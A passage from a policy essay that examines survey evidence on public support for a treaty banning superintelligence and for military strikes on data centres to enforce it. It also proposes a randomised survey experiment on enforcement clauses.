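FLI's 64 per cent combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept superintelligence after enough testing. Any treaty would disappoint one of these groups. The British question described the technology more simply, but respondents might reasonably have thought a chess computer or a chatbot was already smarter than they were.

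Neither headline question mentioned the drawbacks of a ban on advanced AI, which could include slower medical research, lower share prices or inspectors at a local employer. Bechtel and Scheve's respondents were much less enthusiastic about climate agreements that cost more. The headline questions also did not ask people to choose between a promise with no enforcement, a treaty with sanctions and one that allowed air strikes. The results are good evidence that Americans and Britons dislike the race to superintelligence, but much weaker evidence about which treaty they would support.

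### From signing the treaty to bombing a data centre

People who support a treaty may still oppose an attack it allows. In a *Washington Post* poll a few days before the United States bombed Iran in June 2025, 70 per cent of Americans considered Iran's nuclear programme at least a somewhat serious threat, but only 25 per cent supported American air strikes. Another 45 per cent opposed them, and the rest were unsure.

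Security Council approval makes people somewhat more willing to support military action. In a 2004 article, the political scientists Terrence Chapman and Dan Reiter studied how presidents' approval ratings changed when the United States used or threatened force between 1945 and 2001. The ratings rose by up to 9 points more when the Council backed the action. But presidents may have sought its approval mainly for popular causes, so the Council's vote may not account for the whole difference.

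A Gallup poll taken days before the 2003 invasion of Iraq found that nearly six in ten Americans favoured invading within a week or two. Support was 54 per cent if the UN Security Council rejected a resolution allowing the war, and 47 per cent if the Bush administration did not ask for a final vote. Americans were apparently more willing to support a president who sought approval and failed than one who never sought it. An experiment in Japan by Atsushi Tago and Maki Ikeda, published in 2015, likewise found that respondents gave the United States some credit for trying to win the Council's approval.

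These findings favour a treaty that requires governments to seek approval before a strike. The MIRI drafts have no such requirement. Joseph Grieco and colleagues argued in 2011 that an international body gives citizens a second opinion on their leaders. Its approval mattered most to Americans who had little confidence in the president but valued the institution. An AI council might have a similar effect once people knew and trusted it, but few voters would have heard of it at first.

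Public support for a strike also depends on which country is the target. In experiments published in 2013, Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks described a country that was developing nuclear weapons and asked whether people would support attacking its nuclear sites. Among Americans, 53 per cent supported the attack if the country was not a democracy and 42 per cent if it was. The figures for Britons were 34 and 21 per cent. A strike on Ruritania's warehouse might therefore divide the American public about evenly if Ruritania were a dictatorship, and fail to win a majority if it were a democracy. Support could be lower still, because most people already understand the danger of nuclear weapons, and a government would find it harder to explain why it had to destroy a building full of computers.

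A written promise could still make people more willing to act. Tomz and Weeks found in 2021 that Americans were much more willing to defend a country under attack if the United States had a formal alliance with it. Respondents worried about their country's reputation and felt a moral duty to keep its word. Article XII would probably have a weaker effect, because it permits a strike without requiring one.

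### An experiment that would settle more of this

No published survey appears to have tested how different enforcement clauses change support for a ban on superintelligence, or asked whether people would accept air strikes on data centres. Researchers could do both with a fairly simple experiment.

The researchers would describe the same ban to everyone, with the same definition of superintelligence and the same list of members, but randomly assign each person one of five versions of its enforcement terms. The first would contain only the prohibition, the second would add inspections, and the third would add both inspections and a chip embargo. The last two would also allow air strikes, either after a vote of the treaty's council or on the decision of any member alone. Each person would then say whether their government should sign.

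Later in the survey, respondents would learn that inspectors had found a forbidden training run in another country. The researchers would vary whether that country had nuclear weapons, whether it had joined the treaty, and how many workers a strike would probably kill. Respondents would then say whether their government should impose an embargo, sabotage the data centre, bomb it or do nothing.

The researchers would need about 1,570 people for each version, or nearly 8,000 in every country, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points between two versions. They should include China and the United States, whose data centres the ban would mainly affect, and the Netherlands, whose companies would lose sales. Results from Kenya or India would show how people view the clause in countries that expect others to enforce it. Chinese respondents might not answer freely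 about military policy, so the researchers would have to treat those results with caution.

A clause on military force could affect support for joining the ban differently from support for a strike. If it made people less willing to join but more willing to support a strike, drafters would have to decide which mattered more. If it reduced support for joining without increasing support for a strike, the ban would lose supporters without making its threat more believable.
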